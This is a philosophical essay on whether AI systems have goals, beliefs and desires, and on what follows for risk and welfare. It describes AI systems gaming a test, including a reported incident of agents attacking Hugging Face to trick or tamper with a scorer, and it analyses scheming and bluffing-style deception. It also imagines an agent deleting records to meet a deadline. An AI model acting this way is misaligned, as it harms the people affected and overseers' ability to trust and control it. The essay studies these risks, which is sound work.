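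Current language models make this choice less clear because they can adapt without changing their weights. If the prompt for a grid game says that the "left" and "right" commands have swapped, a capable model will probably swap its moves. It then passes the test by itself, at least for changes that can be described in a prompt. A separate experiment would be needed to test whether it also adapts to changes that the prompt doesn't mention.

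### Relative to a description, or a fact about interventions

Rajcic and Søgaard hold that measures of goal-directedness only show how well a formal model fits a system. Discovery of agents seems to support them, since the same thermometer can be a decision, a utility or neither. But the experimenters can be wrong in each case, because once they have stated the variables, the interventions and how long the system has to adapt, their expectations don't determine whether the mouse changes its policy. "The thermostat is an agent" is incomplete in the same way as "Reno is to the west", and both become true or false when someone fills in the missing part.

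A realist may want to know which choice of variables is right. If any choice is allowed, there are many facts about agency and no reason to call one of them the fact about what the system is. Causal abstraction raised the same problem about which mappings to allow. The practical purpose often settles the choice. People who want to know whether a deployed model will get around a new restriction need to test it with its weights fixed, while people who want to know what further training would do have to include the training.

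An instrumentalist can accept all of this, because the test is about behaviour under interventions. A lookup table with an entry for every combination of ice and cheese would also pass it. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the definition under the name *functional agency* and separates it from claims about experience.

Rajcic and Søgaard also object that an influence diagram with one agent treats any others as background noise. Kenton and colleagues allow several agents, but only by assuming that each one's policy is a best reply to the others' at every point. Real agents often don't meet this condition, and then the procedure isn't guaranteed to produce the right diagram.

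### Agents and devices

A 2018 definition is openly relative to the observer. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of a system's behaviour. One describes it as a *device*, which reacts to its inputs by fixed rules, and the other as an *agent*, which acts to achieve a goal. They start by giving the two explanations equal probability, and Bayes' rule then gives

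*P*(agent | behaviour) = *A* / (*A* + *B*)

where *A* is the probability of the behaviour averaged over all the goals they consider, and *B* is its probability averaged over all the devices.

They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to its last move and to the square in front of it. An agent wanted one of the balloons and took the shortest route, apart from some mistakes. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

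| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the straight path, a difference of 6.85 makes the agent explanation about 940 times as probable as the device explanation. The triangle still counts as an agent when it takes nearly twice as many steps as it needs, because simple reactions would probably not get it to that balloon at all.

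The fifth row shows how much the result depends on the observer. The figure of 30.3 is for agents that can change their minds about which balloon they want. If each agent must keep one goal throughout, the figure for the same triangle path rises to 92.1, and the device explanation is clearly favoured. Orseau and colleagues accept this, and say that the probability reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

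Kenton and colleagues object that the method fails when a system makes only one choice between two options, since no description in terms of goals could be shorter than the choice. They also think it may count things that are optimal by accident as agents, like the rock in the pipe, because it considers only what a system actually does. Their own test avoids both problems but requires experiments, while Orseau's group can work from a recording.

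In the balloon experiments, the experimenters could make the triangle follow any path. By the causal definition, a triangle on a fixed path is not an agent, but the triangle together with the person steering it is. Orseau's method gives the same probability whether the path is fixed or a person is steering.

### Belief, intention and deception in games

Researchers have used causal games, which are influence diagrams for several agents, to define mental states as well as agency. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) sets out definitions of belief, intention and deception that refer only to behaviour. These definitions are largely the work of Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues.

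Roughly, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as it would after observing that the proposition is true, and would act differently after observing that it is false. An agent intentionally causes an outcome if getting that outcome is reason enough for it to choose its policy over some alternative. *S* deceives *T* about a proposition if *S* intentionally causes *T*'s decision, *T* falsely believes the proposition, and *S* does not believe it.

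In the paper's example, *S* knows whether its army is strong or weak. It can defend its position or retreat, and *T* then decides whether to attack. *S* always defends. *T*'s best policy is to attack only if *S* retreats, so *T* never attacks. When the army is weak, *T* has a false belief, because it acts as it would if it had seen that the army was strong. The test for intention is what *S* would do if *T* were certain not to attack anyway. *S* would switch to the honest policy of defending when strong and retreating when weak, so it was bluffing in order to prevent the attack.

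Researchers can use these definitions to identify deception in a trained system without probes or access to its weights. Developers can also use them to test the effect of a change in training, such as whether a penalty eliminates the bluff.

A realist would say that these definitions leave out the deceiver's state of mind. *S* defends whether it is strong or weak, so its behaviour doesn't depend on its strength. By the rough definition above, it therefore has no belief about its strength, even though it has just looked at its own army. It still meets the third condition for deception, because that condition requires only that *S* not believe that it is strong. The usual account of lying is stricter, since it requires the liar to believe that the statement is false. A bluffer who had never checked its own strength would also count as deceptive under these definitions.

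An agent can also act as if something is true without believing it. A cautious builder who plans for the highest possible costs acts just like one who has learned that costs will be high. Some moths have wing spots that look like an owl's eyes. Birds that avoid them act as if there were an owl, and if birds never attacked moths, natural selection would stop favouring the spots. If the lineage counts as an agent, the moths deceive the birds without anything in a moth representing owls. Biologists call this deception, but someone building a detector that looks for a deceptive state in a network's activations needs a narrower concept, because there is no such state in a case like this.

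### Causal models that robust agents must have learned

The causal definition requires that agents adapt, but it doesn't specify how well they must adapt or what they must know to do so. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent that adapts well enough to a sufficient range of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment.

The theorem covers a single decision with a known utility function, where the decision affects the utility but not the environment, and the best policy depends on the environment. A *local* intervention changes a variable without making it depend on other variables. Suppose an agent is told which local intervention, or random mixture of them, has occurred, and always responds optimally. Its policies then determine the whole causal graph, with all the probabilities, over everything that influences the utility.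 The result holds for almost all environments. The exceptions need finely tuned parameters, such as ones that make a variable affect how much the outcome varies but never its average.

The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose a woman scores 1 for taking an umbrella when it rains or leaving it at home when it doesn't, and 0 otherwise. A machine forces rain on a known fraction *f* of days, and the natural chance of rain on the others is *r*. Rain then has probability *f* + (1 − *f*)*r*, and she should take the umbrella once this exceeds one half. If she switches when *f* reaches 0.375, an observer can work out that

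*r* = (0.5 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375) = 0.2

without ever looking at the weather. Interventions on other variables reveal how they affect the rain, and so on back through the graph.

Real agents make mistakes, and an agent's *regret* is how much expected utility it loses compared with the best policy. Richens and Everitt show that when regret is small, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to it, and weak causal links may be missing from the recovered graph. They also prove a converse: an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret, for any utility that depends on the same variables.

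### World models from goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider new goals rather than new environments. People use the term "world model" for many things, including video generators and learned simulators (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026), but Richens and colleagues mean an estimate of the *transition function*, the probability *P* that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. This is more than the record of the current board that probes found in Othello-GPT.

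They assume an environment with finitely many states, fixed probabilities, at least two actions, and some route from every state to every other. The agent sees the full state and always does the same thing given the same goal and history. Goals can be sequences such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between sequences, and the *depth* *n* is the number of steps in the longest one. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The agent's policy then determines an estimate *P̂* with

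|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a mouse that slips a quarter of the time, *P* is 0.75. If the mouse can handle goals of depth 101 with δ = 0.1, the error is at most √(0.375/90), or about 0.065. With δ = 0.5 it is at most 0.087, so even an agent that fails fairly often must have learned a lot about the ice. But for a rare event with *P* = 0.001, the bound at δ = 0.1 is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability, so the agent may know almost nothing about how often the event happens.

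To extract the estimate, researchers offer the agent a choice between two goals. Both involve returning to the same state *n* times and taking the same action each time. One goal is for the action to lead to *s*′ at most *r* times, and the other is for it to lead there more than *r* times. The agent's actions show which goal it is pursuing. With 100 attempts and *P* = 0.75, an ideal mouse pursues "more than *r*" when *r* is small and switches to "at most *r*" when *r* reaches 75, the median number of successes. The researchers infer the agent's probability estimate from the value of *r* at which it switches.

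Richens and colleagues prove, however, that nobody could recover anything about the transition probabilities from the policy of an agent that cares only about the next step, even if that policy is optimal. A mouse with such goals needs to know which action is more likely to get it to the right-hand square, but not whether the chance is 0.6 or 0.9.

Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the procedure's accuracy. The average error was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments that agents can only partly observe, a case Richens and colleagues had left open.

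An agent needs less causal knowledge to do well at new goals than to cope with a changed environment. Suppose a switch turns on a lamp and a light meter registers it at once. A robot that knows what usually follows from pressing the switch can achieve any goal about the lamp and the meter without knowing which of them affects the other. It needs to know this only when the environment changes, such as when someone covers the meter.

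### Recoverable from a policy, represented in a network

Richens and colleagues say that general agents "contain" world models and that learning a general agent's policy is "informationally equivalent" to learning a world model. They add that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model, for planning or anything else. A realist also has to ask whether the theorem shows that the agent represents the model's probabilities at all.

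A state doesn't represent everything that can be worked out from it. The number 323 determines its prime factors, 17 and 19, but a house with 323 on the door doesn't represent 17. Hewitt and Liang raised a similar worry about powerful probes, which can do much of the computation themselves. Richens and colleagues reply that their procedure uses no labels, so it cannot have learned the environment from anything except the policy. That answers the worry about where the information came from, but it doesn't show that the information was in a form the agent could use, since the researchers ask the hundred questions and find the switching point.

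The information is also spread over many runs. On any one run, the agent has a single goal and a single value of *r*, and its activations need only enough information to choose between two options. Richens and colleagues are right that the activations must contain the world model if the policy does, but only when the activations for all the goals are taken together. The theorem is compatible with a network that never has a state for "0.75" while it runs, and so supports at most what Chalmers would call a standing state in the weights.

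A lookup table would also satisfy the theorem. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities. A table that stored the answers to the extraction questions, for each transition and each *r* from 0 to 100, would need 202,000 entries, and one that covered all goals of that depth would be vastly larger. A network that stored something close to the 2,000 probabilities and calculated the rest would need far less space. The limited size of networks is therefore a good reason to expect a trained network to have an internal model, but this reason doesn't come from the theorem.

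The theorem is also about the true environment, but a representation has to be able to be wrong. If the woman with the umbrella thinks the natural chance of rain is 0.4, she will switch at the wrong point, and her regret will rise. Richens and colleagues offer a second version for such cases, which assumes that the agent does well by the standards of its own world model. The procedure then returns that model, mistakes included, so it could reveal a false belief. But as they say, this amounts to assuming that the agent has a world model, which is what a realist wants to establish.

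Richens and colleagues raise a similar objection to interpretability. In the Othello experiments, researchers edited the network's record of the board and checked that its moves changed to match. Richens and colleagues argue that requiring this kind of consistency is close to assuming a causal world model from the start, and so risks circular reasoning. But the researchers tested for consistency instead of assuming it. They counted the network's errors after the edits, and it could have failed the test.

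An experiment of that kind could settle the question for the mouse. Researchers would look for a state or weight that carries the slip probability, change it from 0.25 to 0.75, and give the network many unrelated goals. If the network pursues them all as if the ice were much more slippery, the goals share one internal model. In a lookup table, changing an entry would affect only the goals that use it. The Sokoban networks are already a similar case, because the weights that extend their plans encode how a move changes a box's position.

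Extraction from behaviour works even on models whose weights are private, and it doesn't need a new probe after every round of training. But it can miss knowledge that a probe might find, because an agent may understand its environment well and still plan badly. It also depends on knowing the agent's goals. Given any two of the environment, the goal and the policy, researchers can try to infer the third. If a model has been told to pursue one goal but is pursuing another, the procedure will give a false picture of what the model has learned.

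### Realism about active inference

Cognitive scientists have a parallel dispute about *active inference*, a theory on which perception and action both serve to reduce the mismatch between what a system senses and what it expects. Its models usually minimise a quantity called free energy,

*F* = E_*q*[ ln *q*(*s*) − ln *p*(*o*, *s*) ]

where *o* is what the system senses, *s* is the hidden state of the world, *p* is a model of how the two are related, and *q* is the system's current guess about *s*. Perception improves the guess, and action changes what the system senses next. Richens and colleagues quote Karl Friston, the theory's founder, as saying that an agent does not have a model of its world but *is* one. Taken literally, this would make it unnecessary to look for a world model inside the agent.

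Instrumentalists argue that these models cannot be true descriptions of how a mind is built, because several different models can explain the same behaviour and because the models are heavily idealised. For instance, modellers often treat guesses about different hidden causes as independent, which is unlikely to be exactly true of any brain. In *Reclaiming Realism for Active Inference Models*, Wu and Jiang (2026) reply that realists don't need a model to match reality perfectly. They build on Kirchhoff, Kiverstein and Robertson's argument that the instrumentalists attack an overly literal form of realism. Wu and Jiang's alternative, *Emergent Pattern Realism*, holds that an idealised model can capture patterns that arise from lower-level processes and exist whether or not anyone describes them.

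Idealisation alone doesn't support instrumentalism. Kenton's procedure assumes a perfectly rational mouse, but an experimenter who changes the ice still learns something about a real mouse. Rival models are a bigger problem for realism. If two models with different hidden states predict the same behaviour, their success supports what they have in common but gives no reason to believe in either one's hidden states.

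Wu and Jiang could accept that, since they are realists about patterns. But then they and the instrumentalists may both be right, because a pattern can be real even if nothing in the process that made it corresponds to it, as with Dennett's bars of dots. The instrumentalists deny that the models describe the architecture of the mind. To answer that denial, someone would have to find neurons that carry the guess *q*, change their activity, and see whether the animal's perception and actions both shift as the model predicts.

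## Conclusions about risk and welfare that depend on the position taken

Some arguments about the dangers of AI depend on what a goal is. A well-known one concerns *scheming*, in which a model behaves well in training only so that it can gain power later. In his report *Scheming AIs*, the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith discusses several reasons to expect scheming, and thinks some version of the *counting argument* underlies most of them.

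### Counting the goals that would do well in training

Suppose developers train a coding assistant and reward it when its programs pass their tests. A model that wants its programs to pass will earn the reward. So will a model that wants as many copies of itself as possible to exist in fifty years, if it realises that developers are less likely to change a model that writes good programs. A model that wanted every beach in the world painted blue would have the same reason to write good programs. The counting argument has four premises:

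1. The model pursues goals, understands that it is in training, and can work out the long-term effects of what it does.
2. For almost any long-term goal, performing well in training is a good strategy.
3. Many more goals would therefore lead a model to scheme than to perform well honestly.
4. Training has no strong tendency to select the honest goals.

The conclusion is that training will probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith prefers a "hazy" version of the argument, which he admits is not especially principled. Its claim is only that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so people should take the possibility seriously unless someone explains why training would avoid it.

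Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never learn general rules. They give the example of a network that learned to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 solved problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that fit all the training problems is

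19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

Almost all of these functions get nearly every other problem wrong, yet networks do learn to add, even though they can also represent the bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do badly on new data. These networks fitted their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on a test. Their weights were often close to those of networks that had learned properly.

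Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, the rule of treating outcomes as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them. Its implications depend on how the outcomes are described. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a blog post from May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. Suppose someone draws a random straight line across a circle. The probability that it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle is 1/3 if they choose the line's two ends at random, 1/2 if they choose its distance from the centre at random, and 1/4 if they choose its midpoint at random. None of these is the correct way to draw a random line. Similarly, nobody can say how probable a kind of goal is without knowing something about how training selects networks.

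Carlsmith has replied that, before anyone had seen what networks do, it would have been reasonable to expect them to memorise. He imagines a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know only that Bob ate out, we should think it quite likely that he ate Chinese food. The city also has far more cinemas than golf courses, but learning that Bob plays golf gives us little reason to change our guess about what he eats. Similarly, the discovery that training favours general rules over memorised answers may be only weak evidence about which goals it favours.

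A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay noted a further difference between the two cases. A network that has only memorised its training problems fails on new ones, but a schemer would get them right because it would still be trying to look good. Another commenter cited evidence on the other side. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels solved the problem, although countless strange rules would also have fitted those levels. This suggests that training can select a sensible goal from a huge number of alternatives. But the agent was far too simple to scheme, so the first premise was not true of it.

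The addition example is a good reason to reject the strict version of the argument. It does not justify Belrose and Pope's own conclusion that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is very low, "perhaps 0.1% or less", because refuting one argument for scheming does not provide evidence against it. They do offer some direct evidence against scheming, though they only sketch it. For instance, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to a subtle sign that it could now get away with scheming.

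### A goal stored apart from the rest of the network

Someone could accept that counting functions is a mistake and still think we can count goals. The philosopher Michael Huemer proposes applying the principle of indifference only to whatever explains everything else. Under this proposal, if a model's goal explains its behaviour, we should treat different goals, rather than different behaviours, as equally likely, and the comparison with addition no longer works.

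Belrose and Pope say that this defence relies on *goal realism*, the view that goals are more fundamental than behaviour in explaining what an AI does. They associate it with a picture in which a network has a "goal slot" and a separate engine for achieving whatever goal it holds. In this picture, replacing the beaches with copies of the model would redirect all of the network's planning ability to the new goal. Carlsmith also describes this picture, but as one that other people's analyses often assume.

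Belrose and Pope instead propose *goal reductionism*, the view that talk of goals is only a way of classifying patterns of behaviour. On this view, a model learns many rules of thumb that different contexts activate, and people may summarise the result as a goal for convenience. Belrose and Pope are optimistic about prediction because a model that imitates its training data well can usefully be described as pursuing the same goals that people would see in the data. They accept that the data may illustrate conflicting goals, and that nobody knows which will dominate in unfamiliar situations.

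Goal realism in this sense is a stronger claim than realism about goals in general. A realist only has to hold that a system has a goal regardless of who describes it, and that goal could be spread across the whole network. The Sokoban player's tendency to get boxes onto targets seems to be in weights that connect many channels, and the maze network's goal did not appear to be in one replaceable part. A realist can accept both findings, so evidence against goal slots is not evidence for instrumentalism.

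One argument against goal slots is that they are inefficient. Belrose and Pope quote Beren Millidge, who points out that a system able to pursue any goal has to store information that is useless for its present goal and cannot take shortcuts that work only for that goal. Training usually gets better results from a network that specialises.

Belrose and Pope also argue that an explicit objective inside a system may not be the goal that best describes what the system does. They imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes *N* plans for an operation, a classifier estimates the chance that each will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If *N* is small, the result depends mostly on what the language model tends to propose. If *N* is enormous, the system finds plans that fool the classifier, such as telling staff to clean the operating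 theatre constantly and never operate. The system does not look for clever ways to prevent lawsuits in either case, such as blackmailing the hospital's managers.

This example is a problem for any realist who would identify the planner's goal by finding the part that scores plans. It is less reassuring about more capable systems, because the planner never predicts what its plans will do, and its classifier only recognises features found in past plans that led to lawsuits. A system that searched through plans by predicting their consequences, as the Sokoban network seems to do on a small scale, might pursue its objective much more flexibly.

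### Clean and messy goal-directedness

In *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, a section of his report, Carlsmith treats the goal slot as one end of a spectrum. In a system with *clean* goal-directedness, the goal is separate from the knowledge and reasoning that serve it. In a *messy* system, goal-directed behaviour comes from a tangle of local habits, impulses and desires, and the goals are hard to separate from the beliefs or abilities.

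He thinks people are somewhere in the middle. They can often do an unfamiliar task decently on the first attempt, which requires general reasoning about means and ends. But they also act on impulse, such as by taking a biscuit because they walked past the jar. Messiness can also be useful. An experienced bond trader with good instincts will often do better than someone who reasons through every trade, though those instincts might fail with cryptocurrency.

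Messiness makes some stories about scheming less plausible. If a model's goals are mixed up with its abilities, a small change to the weights is unlikely to give it a new goal and leave everything else working. A schemer might also perform worse than an honest model. Carlsmith compares two workers on a factory farm. Bob cares about animals and took the job to earn money for animal charities, while Fred enjoys doing the work efficiently. Bob will probably be slower however hard he tries, because he finds the work distressing and handles the animals more gently. If schemers have a similar disadvantage, training might weed them out. But Carlsmith also notes that spies can work effectively for governments they despise.

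Scheming may also require cleaner goal-directedness than the tasks in training do. An honest assistant can rely on habits for much of its good behaviour, but a schemer has to behave well because it calculates that doing so still serves its real goal, and it must be ready to stop when that changes. AlphaStar, a model trained to play the strategy game StarCraft, adapts to its opponents to win, but it would need to be much more goal-directed to play well as part of a long-term plan for gaining power.

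None of this shows that messy systems are safe, because people are messy and some of them scheme, even when an employer has selected them for good behaviour. People are also the main difficulty for goal reductionism as an argument against scheming. If goals are only patterns in behaviour, this is presumably true of people's goals too, yet someone who buys a ticket to New York because she wants to go there has represented her destination and how to reach it. In his reply to Belrose and Pope, Carlsmith says that a model that reasoned about its goals in this way would be goal-directed in a fairly robust sense. Elsewhere in the discussion, one of the two told another commenter that they had not meant to deny that some AIs will be well described as having goals. If so, goal reductionism makes it harder to count goals but does not rule out a model that plans to deceive its developers.

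### Which premises survive

The first premise can still hold if a model has no goal slot, since people can make long-term plans without one, as far as anyone knows. But researchers have to establish it for each model by finding out how far ahead the model plans and how much of its behaviour depends on those plans. The second premise holds only in a weaker form, because a messy schemer may resemble Bob.

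The third premise loses most of its meaning. People could at least try to list what a goal slot might contain, but if a network has no such slot, a goal is a summary of how the whole network behaves, and the number of possible goals depends on how finely people distinguish the summaries. For example, wanting the beaches painted blue could count as one goal, or as a thousand if each shade counts separately.

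The fourth premise needs separate support even if there is a slot, because training might fill it with some goals much more often than others. In a comment below *Counting arguments in AI safety*, its author illustrates this with an example from biology. Only a tiny fraction of the possible sets of DNA that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs, but this doesn't mean that intelligent animals rarely have legs, because natural selection favoured legs. The author thinks counting arguments provide some evidence, but less of it the further they are from how developers actually train models. The author also thinks nobody yet knows how hard it is to design a training process that reliably produces AIs that won't kill people.

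A model that could plan far enough ahead might perform well for an ulterior reason, and its good performance would not reveal this. This is true whether the model stores its goal in one place or has it only as a pattern across many habits. But the possibility of such a model doesn't establish how probable it is.

### Goals as predictions about new situations

An instrumentalist can worry about a model's goals without believing that the model stores them anywhere. The pseudonymous AI safety writer jbkjr (2021) argues in the post *Grokking the Intentional Stance* that being an agent just means behaving in a way that people can reliably predict by attributing beliefs and desires. Suppose the coding assistant has twice deleted a test that its program failed. If "it wants the tests to pass" predicts its behaviour better than "it deletes files when it gets an error", developers who make the tests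 impossible to delete have reason to expect it to look for another way to get them to pass.

In the comments, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objects that this is not enough for an argument about AI risk. Such arguments are about what a system will do in circumstances unlike any yet observed, including ones in which its actions could cause human extinction. A description in terms of goals may have worked well so far, but that doesn't explain why it should keep working in those circumstances. Shah says the argument needs something else, such as details of the system's mechanism, trends measured across many systems, or an analysis of which solutions training tends to favour.

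jbkjr replies that people can require a description to predict behaviour in new kinds of situation as well as familiar ones. To build a description like that, they will want it to match the causes of the behaviour as closely as possible, and so will have to make assumptions about the system's design and training. Shah agrees. Their agreement gives instrumentalists a good reason to look inside networks, although they would treat what they find as evidence for a prediction and not as what makes the attribution true.

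Scheming is an especially difficult case for instrumentalism. "It wants to do its job well" and "it is pretending to want that" predict the same behaviour in training, because a competent schemer does whatever an honest model would do. Carlsmith notes that someone can also decline to choose, and say only that the model reliably gets high reward on its training tasks. Calling it a schemer is a much more detailed theory about what it calculates and why, so an instrumentalist needs evidence that justifies the extra detail. Developers could give the model what looks to it like a safe chance to gain power, though this works only if the model doesn't recognise the test. They could also look for internal states that distinguish the two descriptions before the model's behaviour does.

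Researchers can test such methods on models with hidden goals that someone already knows. But investigators might work out the goal entirely from the model's answers. That would be enough for an instrumentalist, but a realist would still not know where the network keeps the goal or whether it is in one place. A method that finds a goal researchers trained into a model on purpose might also miss one that developed by accident.

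### A motive read from transcripts

Investigators of real incidents have no known answer to check their conclusions against. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report on how OpenAI's agents came to attack the AI company Hugging Face during a test of the agents' hacking skills. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conclude in the report that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by a wish to understand how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than a wish to steal answers.

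They base this on what the agents wrote, mainly more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, says the most common reason the agents gave in this reasoning was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. Others wanted the solution to a particular task, or access to shared infrastructure or credentials.

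Chains of thought can be inaccurate about why a model does something, but here the agents wrote their reasons before they acted, and other agents read and acted on their messages, so the text helped produce the behaviour. The proposed motive also explains why the agents put so much effort into the scorer, which a desire for the answers would not. They had already worked out how to produce correct answers, and their effort is hard to understand without their false belief that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. An interpretationist would consider the attribution well supported, but a representationalist would also want to know whether an internal state with that content drove the actions, and the messages and transcripts provide only indirect evidence of that.

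There are practical reasons for caution too. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they describe as significantly worse than human researchers'. They also could not run new experiments on the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

The motive they attribute is narrower than a standing goal. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, how it arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. Someone would have to answer those questions before using the motive to predict what similar agents will do next. The motive also does not amount to scheming in Carlsmith's sense, which involves a plan to gain power later, but an agent that wants a passing score on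 its current task can do a great deal of damage without such a plan.

### Desires and welfare

Whether AI systems can be harmed also depends partly on what it takes to want something. On *desire-satisfaction* theories of welfare, things go well for someone to the extent that they get what they want, so a system with no real desires could not be harmed. On *hedonist* theories, only pleasure and suffering matter, so a system with desires could be harmed only if it could also feel.

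*Language agents* are programs that combine a language model with a memory, in which they store observations, plans and goals as text. Suppose a library uses one to catalogue its books. Its memory contains a note to finish by Friday, which it reads each morning to plan its day. On Thursday, the librarian switches it off before it has finished. On a desire-satisfaction theory of welfare, this is bad for the agent only if it wanted to finish.

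A representationalist has an unusually easy search here, because the goal is written in the file and the agent uses the file to make plans. If the librarian changes "catalogue the books" to "repair the bindings" and the agent makes sensible plans for repairs, the file is close to being a goal slot. But the librarian filled it, so counting the goals that training might have produced gives no evidence about this one. A representationalist could still doubt that the agent wants to finish, because the language model might treat the file as an instruction to follow, as an employee can carry out a plan without caring whether it succeeds.

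An interpretationist cares less about what the file does than about whether attributing a desire to finish the catalogue reliably predicts what the agent does when a shelf is missing or the scanner breaks. If it does, the agent has that desire, and on a desire-satisfaction theory something bad happened to it on Thursday. Together, these views risk attributing welfare to far too many things. According to jbkjr, Dennett was willing to attribute about half a dozen beliefs and desires to a thermostat, but hardly anyone thinks that opening a window on a cold day is bad for the thermostat.

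Dennett's account can distinguish the two systems, though he didn't intend it as a theory of welfare. The same thermostat could control the water level in a tank if someone connected it to different equipment, so little about it makes its "desire" a desire for warmth. As a system gets more ways to perceive and act on its surroundings, it becomes harder to reinterpret its states without changing how it works. The library agent reads titles, asks the librarian questions and corrects its mistakes, so its states fit cataloguing much more closely than a thermostat's states fit temperature. This makes it more plausible that the agent wants something in particular, but it doesn't explain why getting it should be good for the agent.

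If desires depended on the observer, welfare would too. Dennett imagined Martians who could predict people's every movement from physics alone, without attributing beliefs or desires to them. jbkjr takes this to show that people would not really be believers to the Martians. On a desire-satisfaction theory of welfare, it would seem to follow that the Martians could frustrate everything people want without harming them. jbkjr's post also gives a more convincing account, on which the Martians would have missed a pattern that exists whether or not they use it. Their ignorance would then make no difference to the harm.

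A dispositional account might lead to yet another conclusion. Schwitzgebel includes dispositions to have certain feelings among those that make up a belief, and someone could say the same about desire. Wanting to finish the catalogue would then involve being disposed to feel disappointed on Thursday. An agent that planned and acted just as a disappointed librarian would, but felt nothing, would have only some of the dispositions that make up a desire.

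The instrumentalist's standard works better for risk than for welfare. If the agent deletes the library's records to meet its deadline, the damage is the same whether or not it really wanted to finish, so a description that predicts the deletion is enough for the librarian. But even a description that predicts the agent's behaviour perfectly may not settle whether switching the agent off is bad for it. An instrumentalist therefore needs some other reason to care about the agent's desires, and a realist who finds the desire in the network still needs a theory of welfare that explains why satisfying it matters.
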